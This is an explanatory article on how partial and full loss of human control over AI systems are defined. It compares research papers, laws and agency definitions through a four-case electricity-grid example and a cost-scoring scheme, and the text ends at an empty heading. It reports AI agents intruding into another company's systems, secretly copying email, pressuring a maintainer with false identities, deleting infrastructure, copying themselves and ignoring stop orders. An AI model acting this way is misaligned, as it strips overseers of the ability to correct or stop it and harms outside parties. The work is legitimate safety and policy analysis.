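# Partial and full loss of control to AI systems: how the two are defined and told apart

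## What does it mean to control an AI system, and to lose that control?

Loss of control, one of the risks most often associated with advanced AI, means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems. People can lose control of the AI systems in a single company, industry or region while keeping it everywhere else, although discussion tends to focus on all of humanity losing control permanently. The loss is partial if people elsewhere still have the means to recover control, and full if no remaining group of people does.

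Few published sources use the words "partial" and "full" to describe loss of control, and writers disagree about what loss of control is. When the safety organisation Apollo Research reviewed the literature for *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), it found no common definition clear enough to act on. Part of the problem is that writers often conflate two meanings of "control".

### Control of a system and control of outcomes

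An operator controls an AI system if they can tell it what to do, correct it when it goes wrong and switch it off. Control of outcomes is broader. People have it when they decide what they want, such as a steady food supply, and reliably get it.

Most of the literature is about control of the system. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, consider control lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. They build on a scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which sorts control by how much the system interprets for itself. Under explicit control, it follows orders literally, which is dangerous if an order is badly worded and impossible if the order is to disobey. Under implicit control, it interprets orders with some common sense. Under intention-based control,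 it works out what the person wants and does that. Under delegated control, it acts without waiting for orders, based on its own judgment of what people would approve of. More latitude makes the system less likely to take an order too literally but harder to predict, so people gain some safety and lose some control. At the far end of the scheme, people have handed over decisions completely, which Yampolskiy counts as a loss of control.

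*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea from safety engineering to AI. A controller is meant to keep a process within set safety limits, and it loses control when the process leaves them. This can happen even when every component, including the AI, works as its makers intended.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from outcomes instead. They define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to "reliably achieve those goals". This excludes travelling faster than light, which is not plausibly attainable; winning the lottery, which nobody can do reliably without cheating; and the sunrise, which will happen whatever anyone does. They call whoever sets the goal an "entity", which may be a person,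 a company or a group as loose as the world's mathematicians, and they call the means of reaching the goal a "system".

People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption is enough. Chin and colleagues cite a December 2025 incident in which Kiro, an AI coding agent at Amazon, deleted and rewrote part of the company's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. The agent had not taken anything over, but customers who depended on the service could not get what they wanted from it.

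### What an entity needs in order to be in control

Chin and colleagues name four aspects of control, drawn largely from cybernetics and management theory.

1. The entity can set goals, and can change them when they stop making sense. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport rebooks the flight and saves the holiday. One who refuses to leave the planned route loses both.
2. It has a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which repeats until it reaches the goal. A thermostat reads the room, compares the reading with the setting and turns the heating on. The loop can break at any step. In 2018 an Uber test car detected a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her, but it never classified her correctly or predicted her path.
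3. It has enough capacity to meet whatever disturbances arrive. The technical name is "requisite variety", from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. A heater that copes with a mild winter may fail in a blizzard, and one that reads the temperature once a year will fail in any weather. Capacity that exists but goes unused does not count either, as with a powerful heater that somebody has capped to save fuel.
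4. The goals of its parts fit its own well enough. A delivery company that pays drivers a bonus for each barcode they scan at the right address may find that a driver scans the code and keeps the parcel.

The third and fourth aspects are in tension, because rules that keep a part from going astray also limit what it can do in an emergency.

The account also expresses control as a function f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s for reaching it, and returns yes or no. An entity is in control of a particular goal g if it has some system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. It is in control without qualification only if f returns yes for every pair of goal and system it chooses. The notation can express a partial loss of control because the answers can differ between goals. For example, a government can be in control of g but not of h, even where h is a sub-goal of g.

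The function is less exact than it looks. Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to whoever sets the goal and to the circumstances, so the function contains no threshold, and two careful observers could reach different answers about the same case.

The definition is also so broad that it counts people who miss a train as having lost control. Chin and colleagues readily accept this and conclude that loss of control has long been common. Such breadth makes it harder to pick out the dangerous cases. The narrower test, whether people can still direct, correct and stop the AI systems, is more useful for identifying when something has gone wrong with AI in particular, though the broader definition is more useful for understanding what people stand to lose by it.

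The opposite objection comes from some social theorists, who hold that nobody controls an economy or a political system in the first place and that outsiders can only "perturb" it. Chin and colleagues answer that this is mostly a difference of framing. By their definition, a government has imperfect control of an economy if it watches how the economy responds and adjusts incentives until it gets roughly what it wanted. This seems right for present purposes, because if nobody ever had control, it would be hard to describe what changes when control is lost.

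### Whose control, and at what level

Chin and colleagues treat control as always relative to who holds it and to the level of the goal. If one of a delivery company's trucks skids off the road, the driver has lost control of the truck, but the company can still deliver the goods by sending a replacement. If an earthquake stops most of its drivers at once, the company has lost control of its deliveries as well.

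Their longer example is the *Titanic*. If the iceberg had opened four watertight compartments to the sea, the crew would have lost only those compartments, but it opened five and they lost the ship. If there had been enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, all the passengers would probably still have reached New York, and the higher goal of getting them there safely would have been met. Some passengers lost their luggage and their schedule but survived and reached America, while the captain lost everything.

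Control over AI systems is relative in the same way. Uuk and colleagues take the developer's point of view, but note that a system that does what its developers want may give its users less control, for instance by refusing an instruction that conflicts with its training. A claim that humans control a system is therefore incomplete until it specifies which humans and what they control, since people can lose control over a lower-level goal while keeping control over the higher-level goal it served.

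### Active and passive loss

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes two ways of losing control. In active loss, AI systems behave in ways that undermine oversight, for example by evading or resisting it. In passive loss, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, which can happen without any AI system resisting. Either kind of loss can be sudden or gradual.

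Passive loss has several causes. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which models how a person and an AI agent might share decisions, takes two from Bengio's report: people come to trust the agent more than they should, or its decisions become too complex or too numerous to check. Uuk and colleagues add competitive pressure, where an organisation hands over decisions because its rivals have.

A human who is formally in charge may therefore control very little. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports from armed conflicts of officers who approved an AI-assisted targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, without examining or understanding how the system had classified the target. As a safeguard, such a person may do more harm than good. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against the "moral crumple zone", in which a person is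 included in the chain of decisions only to absorb liability.

Delegation is not in itself a loss of control. Delegating means giving an AI system authority to decide or act on terms that people can withdraw, and people have long delegated to each other. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on older work about how a principal keeps control over an agent's activity. This work includes the engineering idea of supervisory control, in which people stop operating a process by hand and supervise the automation that operates it. Chin and colleagues compare the supervisor to a shepherd with a dog, who moves the flock without commanding each sheep. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the supervisor needs enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop or constrain the activity. The officer with twenty seconds has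 the authority to refuse but lacks enough information and time.

### How loss of control differs from misalignment, misuse and seizures of power

An AI system is aligned with someone if it pursues the objectives that person intends it to pursue, and misaligned if it pursues others. Whether people have lost control of the system is a different question, which depends on what they can still do. Uuk and colleagues hold that alignment with the developers is sufficient for control but not necessary, because a perfectly aligned system stays controllable and people may be able to keep an unaligned one in check with strong enough safety measures. They caution that how strong the measures must be depends on how capable the system is, and that researchers dispute whether any would work on a highly capable one.

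The claim that alignment is sufficient also has a limit, because it holds for control of the system but not for control of outcomes. An AI system can do a job so well for so long that nobody else is still able to do it. Even if the system pursues the right goals and stops when told to, its owners can't stop it without losing work they depend on.

In misuse, a person uses an AI system to cause harm and the system largely complies. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic on a group, allegedly state-sponsored, that manipulated its Claude Code tool into carrying out much of a cyber-espionage operation. People directed that operation throughout, though not people Anthropic or the victims would have wanted in control. Misuse and loss of control overlap when somebody deliberately builds or instructs an AI system to escape oversight, which Uuk and colleagues include in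 their description of active loss. Such a case is only misuse as long as that person can stop the system, and it becomes loss of control when even that person cannot.

The question of whose control is lost is sharpest when a group of people uses AI to seize power. Chin and colleagues observe that a government can use AI to strengthen its own control at the expense of its citizens'. Those citizens have then lost control over much of what they care about, but to other people rather than to AI. The 2026 edition of Bengio's report, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), limits loss of control to cases where AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control", which excludes systems that a dictator controls. The distinction may be little comfort to the citizens, but it affects the remedy, because someone could still order the systems to stop.

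### The example of an electricity grid

Barrett and colleagues list power grids, financial systems and nuclear command among the critical systems that people might hand to highly capable AI and then lose control of. In a hypothetical example, AI systems run one region's electricity grid. They forecast demand, decide which power stations should run, and operate the switches, so they now carry out all three steps of the control loop. Four versions of this situation differ in what people can still do about it.

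- Case A: people can take the grid back within an hour, and they have practised doing so.
- Case B: people may legally take it back, but nobody can run the grid without the AI.
- Case C: the AI systems carry on after an order to stop, but only in that grid.
- Case D: the AI systems hold enough resources to block recovery anywhere.

Case A looks like delegation. The drills matter as much as the one-hour figure, because without them the figure would be a guess. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends tested response procedures like these, among other measures, for keeping control without a person approving every action.

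In case B, an order to stop would work, but the region would lose power. The same work describes, in general terms, a situation in which an organisation keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Of the four aspects, the region has lost capacity. It may notice no harm for years, and the grid may even run better than before.

There is some evidence that people do lose capacity in this way. Chin and colleagues describe randomised trials in which people worked on problems with an AI assistant that the researchers then withdrew without warning. These people then solved 57% of fraction problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. Solving fractions in a short experiment is very different from operating a grid, so the trials are evidence that the mechanism exists, but not of how large its effect would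 be on grid operators.

The payments company Klarna is a closer example. It reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and it shrank its workforce. It later conceded that it had gone too far and started hiring again. Klarna could recover because people who can do customer service are easy to find. A region whose last experienced grid operators have retired would have to train new ones, and it would need electricity in the meantime.

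In case C, people lose the ability to change goals, but only in one place. Chin and colleagues count this as a form of partial loss and compare it to a parliament deadlocked on a single vote, which can otherwise govern normally unless that vote would bring down the government. The loss is active if the systems carry on by hiding from their operators or fighting them. But a system may also carry on because it is running somewhere nobody can reach, such as a blockchain, an example Chin and colleagues give. The order to stop then fails even though the system isn't resisting anyone. Uuk and colleagues regard resistance as harder to recover from, since a system that opposes correction will respond to each attempt. In both versions, people outside the grid keep their own institutions, equipment and expertise, and can use them to address the problem.

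In case D, that outside help can no longer restore control. The AI systems need not run any more of society than they do in case C. They might control the same grid and also have enough money, computing power or leverage over other people to defeat any attempt at recovery, from inside or outside the region.

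## What do existing definitions and risk taxonomies count as loss of control?

Official bodies define loss of control for different purposes. Expert reviews mostly describe a future catastrophe. Legislators and security agencies want something a company can recognise and report, so their definitions include much smaller events. If AI systems running an electricity grid ignored an order to stop in one region, some of these definitions would apply at once, while others would apply only if nobody could see a way to regain control of the grid.

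In the Apollo Research playbook, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that the literature loosely shares the idea that people stop being able to steer AI systems or step in effectively as the systems become more capable. They also checked whether older safety-critical industries had settled on a meaning of "loss of control" that AI policy could borrow, and found that none had. In car safety, the term can refer to a vehicle rotating away from the driver's intended path. In the nuclear industry, it can refer to a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or to a mislaid radioactive source.

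### What people lose

Some definitions of loss of control are based on what people can no longer do. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says control is lost when "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which helps developers meet their duties under the EU AI Act, similarly defines it as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

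Other definitions start from what the AI system does. One, reproduced by Stix and colleagues, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. Under this definition, it is loss of control if a system does any one of seven things: acts contrary to its instructions or programming, breaks rules that its designers or operators set, changes its own safety constraints without authorisation, operates beyond its intended scope, pursues goals that nobody intended, subverts "oversight or shutdown mechanisms", or otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

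The two approaches can classify the same system in opposite ways. Suppose an operator tells a chatbot to reply in English and it replies in French. Read literally, the bill counts this as loss of control because the system acted contrary to its instructions. The UN panel's definition does not, because the operator can correct the chatbot or switch it off. Operators can also lose the ability to stop a system that still does exactly what they ask, and discover this only when they try to stop it. Until then, the bill's definition would not count this as loss of control, because the system has not misbehaved.

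People's ability to stop a system is a better measure of whether they are still in charge than whether the system broke a rule, but it is harder to observe. Anyone with access to the logs can check for a broken rule, while testing whether people can stop the system requires trying to stop it, as in the drills of case A.

A smaller difference is that some writers define the problem as losing control and others as AI systems operating beyond human oversight, as Stix and colleagues note. Oversight can fail before control does, as when an officer approves a target in twenty seconds but could still have refused it.

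The definitions also differ on whose ability counts, and several leave this unclear. "Humans" in the UN panel's definition could mean the people responsible for a system or everyone on Earth. If a grid operator's AI ignores an order to stop but engineers in the next region could still cut it off, control has been lost on the first reading but not on the second. The statement from the 2025 International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai, signed by experts from universities, AI companies and independent organisations, avoids this ambiguity by referring to AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control".

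### Whether people can get control back

Existing definitions differ most on whether humans can regain control. The 2025 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda written jointly by scientists, companies and government institutes, refers to advanced AI systems that "come to operate outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control". Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) sets the same condition. The Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 set of proposals written for the US State Department, goes further, describing an AI system "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact".

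The Gladstone and Singapore wordings set different conditions, since a path to regaining control may be unclear only because nobody has had time to look for it. If the grid's AI systems stopped responding to commands at noon, the operators might have no clear path at one o'clock and a good plan by the evening. The Singapore wording might apply for those few hours, while the Gladstone wording would not apply at any point that day. This makes the Singapore wording an awkward threshold for a permanent loss.

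The EU Code has no such condition and, according to Stix and colleagues, does not necessarily imply that loss of control is irreversible. The Code and Bengio's report cover different ranges of outcomes and imply different timelines. A reversible loss could happen this year, while one with no clear way to regain control probably requires systems more capable than today's. Stix and colleagues single out these two documents because both came out of large consultations, which should have made their definitions the most likely to agree.

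The UN panel's and the senators' definitions don't mention recovery either, which makes them easier to apply while an event is under way. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Hindustan Times dates the intrusion to 11–13 July and OpenAI's detection of suspicious internal activity to 19 July. In the days between, OpenAI could not judge whether it had a clear path to regaining control, because it had not noticed that anything was wrong.

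### How much harm, if any

Several definitions include harm. The Shanghai statement refers to "catastrophic and existential risks", and a report on emergency preparedness by the research organisation RAND refers to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The EU Code doesn't set a level of harm in its definition, but it classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which means developers have to assess and mitigate it.

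California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, sets a much lower and more concrete bar. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which include cases where loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury. The law doesn't define loss of control itself, so in practice companies may decide what to report mainly by whether someone was killed or injured.

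An injury threshold is easy to check, but it can include one event and miss another that is far more worrying as a loss of control. A warehouse robot whose AI model malfunctions and breaks a worker's arm could meet the threshold, even if a colleague switches the robot off seconds later. An AI system that copies itself to servers its developer can't find, and then waits, would not meet it, because nobody is hurt. California's legislators partly dealt with this by separately listing incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This category doesn't require an injury, but it does require deception.

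At the other extreme, the UN panel's definition requires no harm at all. The panel also refers to "severe loss of control", but the full brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, does not estimate how likely such an outcome is or when it might come, according to its web page. The word "severe" suggests that loss of control can also be less than severe, which would make the panel one of the few official bodies to recognize degrees of it. But the panel calls the Hugging Face intrusion a warning of one possible route to loss of control. This is cautious, because the panel's own definition depends only on whether people could reliably direct, constrain or stop the agents.

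Others apply the term more freely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and that OpenAI had lost "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to its agents, according to the Hindustan Times. The same article cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that tracks reported incidents, which counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day over the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in total. The count under the definition in Bengio's report would almost certainly be zero.

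*Signals in the Noise* contains both usages. It reports that the Centre has documented hundreds of real-world incidents, but also that the paper's own methods for detecting loss of control remain untested on real incidents "because none have been confirmed". Most of the hundreds are cases of AI systems deceiving or disobeying people, which the paper elsewhere calls precursors, while the unconfirmed event is the loss of control that they might lead to. A reader who saw only one of the two figures would badly misjudge how often people lose control of AI.

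### How capable the AI has to be

Stix and colleagues found that some writers place loss of control at the point where AI becomes more intelligent than people, while others tie it explicitly to artificial superintelligence. Russell's earlier definition required only a "sufficiently capable machine". The Singapore Consensus gives artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches people across most mental work, as its example of an advanced system. The UN panel's definition requires the system to be autonomous, and the senators' definition can apply to any AI system.

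Laws tend to apply only to certain types of model. California's Senate Bill 53 covers "frontier models", which it identifies by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU Code covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These limits make sense for regulators concerned about the most powerful systems, but they fit the grid example poorly. A utility might run its network with a set of specialised programs, one forecasting demand and another operating switches, none of which is a frontier model or even general-purpose. If those programs stopped responding to operators' commands, people in the region would still lose control of their electricity, but neither the Code nor Senate Bill 53 would obviously apply.

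An AI's capability matters more to whether people can regain control than to whether they lose it in the first place. A simple program can cause a blackout if it controls the switches, but it is much less likely to anticipate engineers' attempts to remove it. A definition that requires recovery to be impossible therefore implies a very capable AI, or one in a very strong position, even if the definition doesn't mention capability.

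### "Control incidents"

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA), and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a definition that avoids most of these disputes by describing an event without addressing who ends up in control. It appears in a document listing ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable AI agents. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in the *National Law Review*, reports that a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those measures to define the agents' task or to ensure human oversight.

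The official term is "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order told US agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" in their official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Despite the name, this definition doesn't require the agents to be superintelligent, as some older definitions do.

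In this definition, "significant" excludes minor deviations, such as a chatbot unexpectedly answering in French. "Implicit" means that an agent can cause an incident by breaking an unwritten limit, provided the operator had imposed it in practice. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page (prompt injection), the agencies treat the action as instructed.

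Another category covers near-misses, which fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A case OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 seems to fit. According to the Hindustan Times, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. But the agencies' examples also include moving physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contacting outsiders and making financial transactions, none of which requires hacking. NIST may eventually build the same division into its main guidance on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response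 Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

The distinction between an incident and a near-miss is different from the distinction between harm and no harm, and commentators have already confused the two. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, in *Eurasia Review*, discusses tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found that no harm resulted. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the figures are a poor guide to how ordinary products behave.

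The article calls this a near-miss. Under the US wording, it looks like an incident, because the agent had gone beyond its task before the maintainer said no. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which also monitors AI events, reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to it. The British case would be a hazard under the OECD's terms, so three reasonable sets of terms give the same event different labels, even though everyone agrees on the facts.

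In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls both the exclusion of adversaries and the document's focus on the companies that run the tests a blind spot. By the co-founder's account, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October 2026, and about half of them reached an outside party. Those parties had never controlled the agents but lost control over their own systems, a loss that a definition based on the operator's limits covers only indirectly. Mitiga sells security services to such parties, but the point holds regardless.

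The exclusion is defensible because investigators of a hijacking need to identify the hijacker, whereas an agent that oversteps by itself raises questions about how its developers trained it. The definition in Bengio's report makes a similar distinction, since an agent under an attacker's command is still under someone's control. The exclusion fails in a rarer case, when an attacker instructs an agent to spread and hide and then can't call it back. The agent's actions would still be "instructed" under the agencies' definition, so they wouldn't count as a control incident, even though nobody could stop the agent.

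A control incident and a loss of control can each occur without the other. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and is switched off a minute later has caused an incident, but its operator could stop it the whole time. In Case B, people lost control without any incident. The AI systems that run the region's grid have never taken an uninstructed action, but retirements and budget cuts have left people unable to run it without them. That loss would not appear in any log of the agents' behaviour.

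### The four grid cases

The table applies the main official definitions to the four cases. "Doubtful" means that the answer depends on how one interprets a word the definition does not define.

| Definition | Case A: people can retake the grid within an hour | Case B: nobody can run the grid without the AI | Case C: the AI ignores an order to stop, in this grid only | Case D: the AI can block recovery anywhere |
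|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | No | Doubtful | Only if there is no clear way back | Yes |
| Singapore Consensus (2025) | No | Doubtful | Only if there is no clear way back | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Doubtful | Yes, if the AI is a general-purpose model | Yes, if the AI is a general-purpose model |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | No | Doubtful | Yes, if "humans" means those responsible | Yes |
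| California's Senate Bill 53 | No | No | Only if a frontier model causes death or injury | Only if a frontier model causes death or injury |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Control incident" (NIST, NSA, CISA) | No | No | Yes, if the AI acts uninstructed | Yes, if the AI acts uninstructed |

None of the definitions treats case A as a loss of control, which is some reassurance that they can tell delegation from its failure.

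Case B is hard to classify. An order to stop would work, so on a plain reading people can still direct, constrain and shut down the systems. The argument for counting it as loss of control depends on the word "reliably". If stopping the AI would black out the region and leave hospitals on emergency generators, officials may never give the order, so their power to stop it isn't very reliable. Bengio's report also recognises passive loss of control, and a region with no experienced operators left is close to that. Still, these texts give a regulator little basis for acting on case B.

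The answers for case C depend partly on why the order fails. If the systems are evading their operators, they are clearly acting without instructions. If they run on a blockchain where no order can reach them, they may still be carrying out their last valid instructions, which is hard to call a control incident. The EU and UN tests cover both versions, because in each the operator can't shut the system down.

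The table also shows that the official definitions are bad at separating case C from case D. The two consensus documents usually separate them, but only because they don't count case C as loss of control. The definitions broad enough to include case C give case D the same label. A government that used one of these would have the same term for a regional emergency that neighbours could help to end and an emergency that nobody could end. The UN panel may intend "severe" to mark the difference, but its public summaries don't define the threshold for severity.

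### Where risk taxonomies put loss of control

Three of the best-known broad taxonomies of AI risk classify risks by criteria other than whether loss of control is partial or full.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues introduced in 2024, merges hundreds of risks from earlier frameworks into one database. It classifies each risk by cause and by subject. The classification by cause covers whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether on purpose or not, and whether before or after deployment. The classification by subject has seven broad domains divided into narrower ones.

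Loss of control has no domain of its own there. Active loss belongs mostly under AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human goals or values, in the domain on AI system safety and failures. Passive loss is closer to the heading on loss of human agency and autonomy, in the domain on human-computer interaction. Cases B and C would therefore fall in different domains, which is reasonable because they have different causes and need different remedies. Cases C and D would be grouped together. Neither classification records how far a loss extends or whether people can reverse it.

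*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) instead classifies societal-scale risks by accountability, using a decision tree. If no particular group is responsible for the technology, the risk comes from diffusion of responsibility. Otherwise, the type of risk depends on whether the makers expected the AI to have so large an effect, whether they expected harm, and whether anyone intended it. The resulting types include AI whose impact is bigger than expected, such as one that leaks from a laboratory, and AI whose large impact was expected but is worse than its makers predicted. The remaining types are harm that makers knowingly tolerate and the use of AI as a weapon by criminals or states.

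Loss of control isn't one of the taxonomy's types, because it can happen in several of them. A grid that a dozen suppliers automated piece by piece, with no one responsible for the whole, would be a case of diffused responsibility. A grid that one utility automated with good intentions and bad results would fall under the "worse than expected" type. These types are useful for working out who should have prevented the loss, but much less useful for judging how much control is left. The taxonomy doesn't grade severity, though it only includes risks that threaten harm on the scale of a society.

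*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), whose lead author, Risto Uuk, also led the 2026 review of evidence on agentic AI, includes control as one of thirteen risk categories drawn from a literature review. The category covers misaligned and rogue AI as well as loss of control itself. Power and irreversible change are separate categories. This leaves room for a loss of control that people could reverse, although the taxonomy doesn't grade losses by reversibility.

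The taxonomy uses "systemic" for threats large enough to affect whole societies or economies. A loss of control can be partial, in that the AI systems' control is limited to one region, and still be systemic if the harm spreads widely enough. In case C, the AI systems control a single grid, but a long blackout could affect supply chains and financial markets far outside it.

Some newer sources do cover losses of control inside one institution or sector. One of the two threat models in *Signals in the Noise*, "Institutional Compromise", concerns an AI agent that an organisation has legitimately installed and that goes on optimising beyond its intended limits. This threat requires only what already exists, whereas the other, a power-seeking agent that escapes and gathers resources, requires abilities that current systems haven't fully shown. The paper also describes how oversight weakens as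 agents prove useful, with operators checking results less critically, losing track of what the agents have done, and gradually handing over authority they never meant to give. It suggests looking for signs of this drift in procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings. Case B would show up there long before anyone tested an order to stop.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), the successor to the 2025 document, singles out AI developers as a sector. They increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including for safety evaluations, so their staff may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. The document treats AI behaviour that undermines control as an early warning of loss of control, whereas the US agencies would record it as an incident. It also devotes a section to societal resilience, on the grounds that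 attempts to prevent harm have not been enough. Planning for failures that society will have to absorb makes sense only if some of them are less than total.

The UN panel likewise expects that a "local failure could spread across organisational and national boundaries", which presupposes that a failure can be local. But neither the panel's summaries nor the Singapore document's overview explains how large a local failure must be to count, or what would make it more than local. Among these sources, only Stix and colleagues explicitly grade loss of control, in three degrees based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. But they exclude human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, so a slow and harmless-looking loss like case B may have no clear place in their scheme either.

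## How does the scale of severity and persistence separate bounded from strict loss of control?

Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by how much harm an event causes and how hard it is to contain. The mildest degree, Deviation, causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily. Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control causes the most severe harm possible, and people can never contain it. The main example is human extinction.

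The Apollo degrees Bounded and Strict resemble partial and full loss of control, and the two classifications will often match. But the Apollo degrees depend largely on damage, while whether a loss is partial or full depends on who still has the means to recover control.

### What the two axes measure

Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the event's "harm trajectory", which means stopping both the AI system from doing further harm and the harmful process it has already started. For example, if an AI system released a virus, the virus would keep spreading even if people switched the system off.

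Persistence concerns whether the harm can be interrupted, not whether the damage can be repaired. Stix and colleagues compare the harm to a row of falling dominoes, which is interrupted when the cascade stops partway, though the fallen dominoes stay down. A blackout that engineers end within an hour therefore has low persistence, even if it ruins a factory that takes years to rebuild.

### How 130 works became 12 scenarios

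Existing definitions disagreed so much that the researchers based their degrees of loss of control on scenarios instead. They reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies, and applied three filters.

The first filter kept passages that explained in detail how an outcome came about, either as a story or as an argument. Leonard Dung's case that AI will probably cause human extinction by 2100, for example, passed because it argues from five explicit premises. The second filter left forty scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control: those in the EU Code of Practice, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus. The researchers had to judge the fit themselves because most of the works never use the term.

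The third filter kept only the 12 scenarios that were specific enough for the researchers to estimate what the outcome would cost. For half of these, they found a published estimate for the same or a very similar event, and for the rest they did a rough calculation. They classed 8 of the scenarios as Bounded, 4 as Strict and none as Deviation.

The third filter favours scenarios with clear-cut outcomes. Extinction therefore passes easily, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this may distort the results slightly. The harm from people gradually losing influence over their own institutions is much harder to quantify.

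### The cost formula

The researchers use the cost of each scenario as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. The costs run from billions to hundreds of trillions of dollars, which is too wide a range for an ordinary axis, so they convert each cost to a score on a logarithmic scale. An event that costs $1 scores 0 and an event that costs $550 trillion scores 100. The formula is:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

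The log10 of a number is the power of 10 that produces it, so the log10 of 1,000 is 3. The fraction's denominator is the log10 of $550 trillion, which is about 14.74. A cost of $1.4 billion has a log10 of about 9.15, so its score is 100 × 9.15 / 14.74, or about 62. A cost of $30 billion has a log10 of about 10.48 and a score of about 71. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points.

The table puts the paper's own cost estimates through this formula.

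| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself to other computers and steals from financial systems | The sum stolen | $3 billion | 64 |
| An AI email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | Extra medical costs in the US | $6.32 billion a year | 66 |
| AI systems that run electricity grids impose blackouts and block human intervention | 5–15% of demand in the US and EU unmet for three months | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
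| A military AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and sets off skirmishes | Published estimates for a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| A cybersecurity AI system locks out administrators ("CyberChain Reaction") | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole US | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| An AI system helps terrorists to make and release biological weapons | COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| People have to physically shut down an automated "production web" | The first three years of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
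| An AI system releases a highly lethal virus | Deaths of 25–35% of humanity, at $50,000 each | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | World wealth, averaged with an estimate based on the value of lives | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

Stix and colleagues say in a footnote that their costs start at $30 billion, but the least costly scenario in their appendix is the $3 billion theft. Both figures are above the threshold for Bounded, so the discrepancy doesn't change their classifications.

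### The two boundaries

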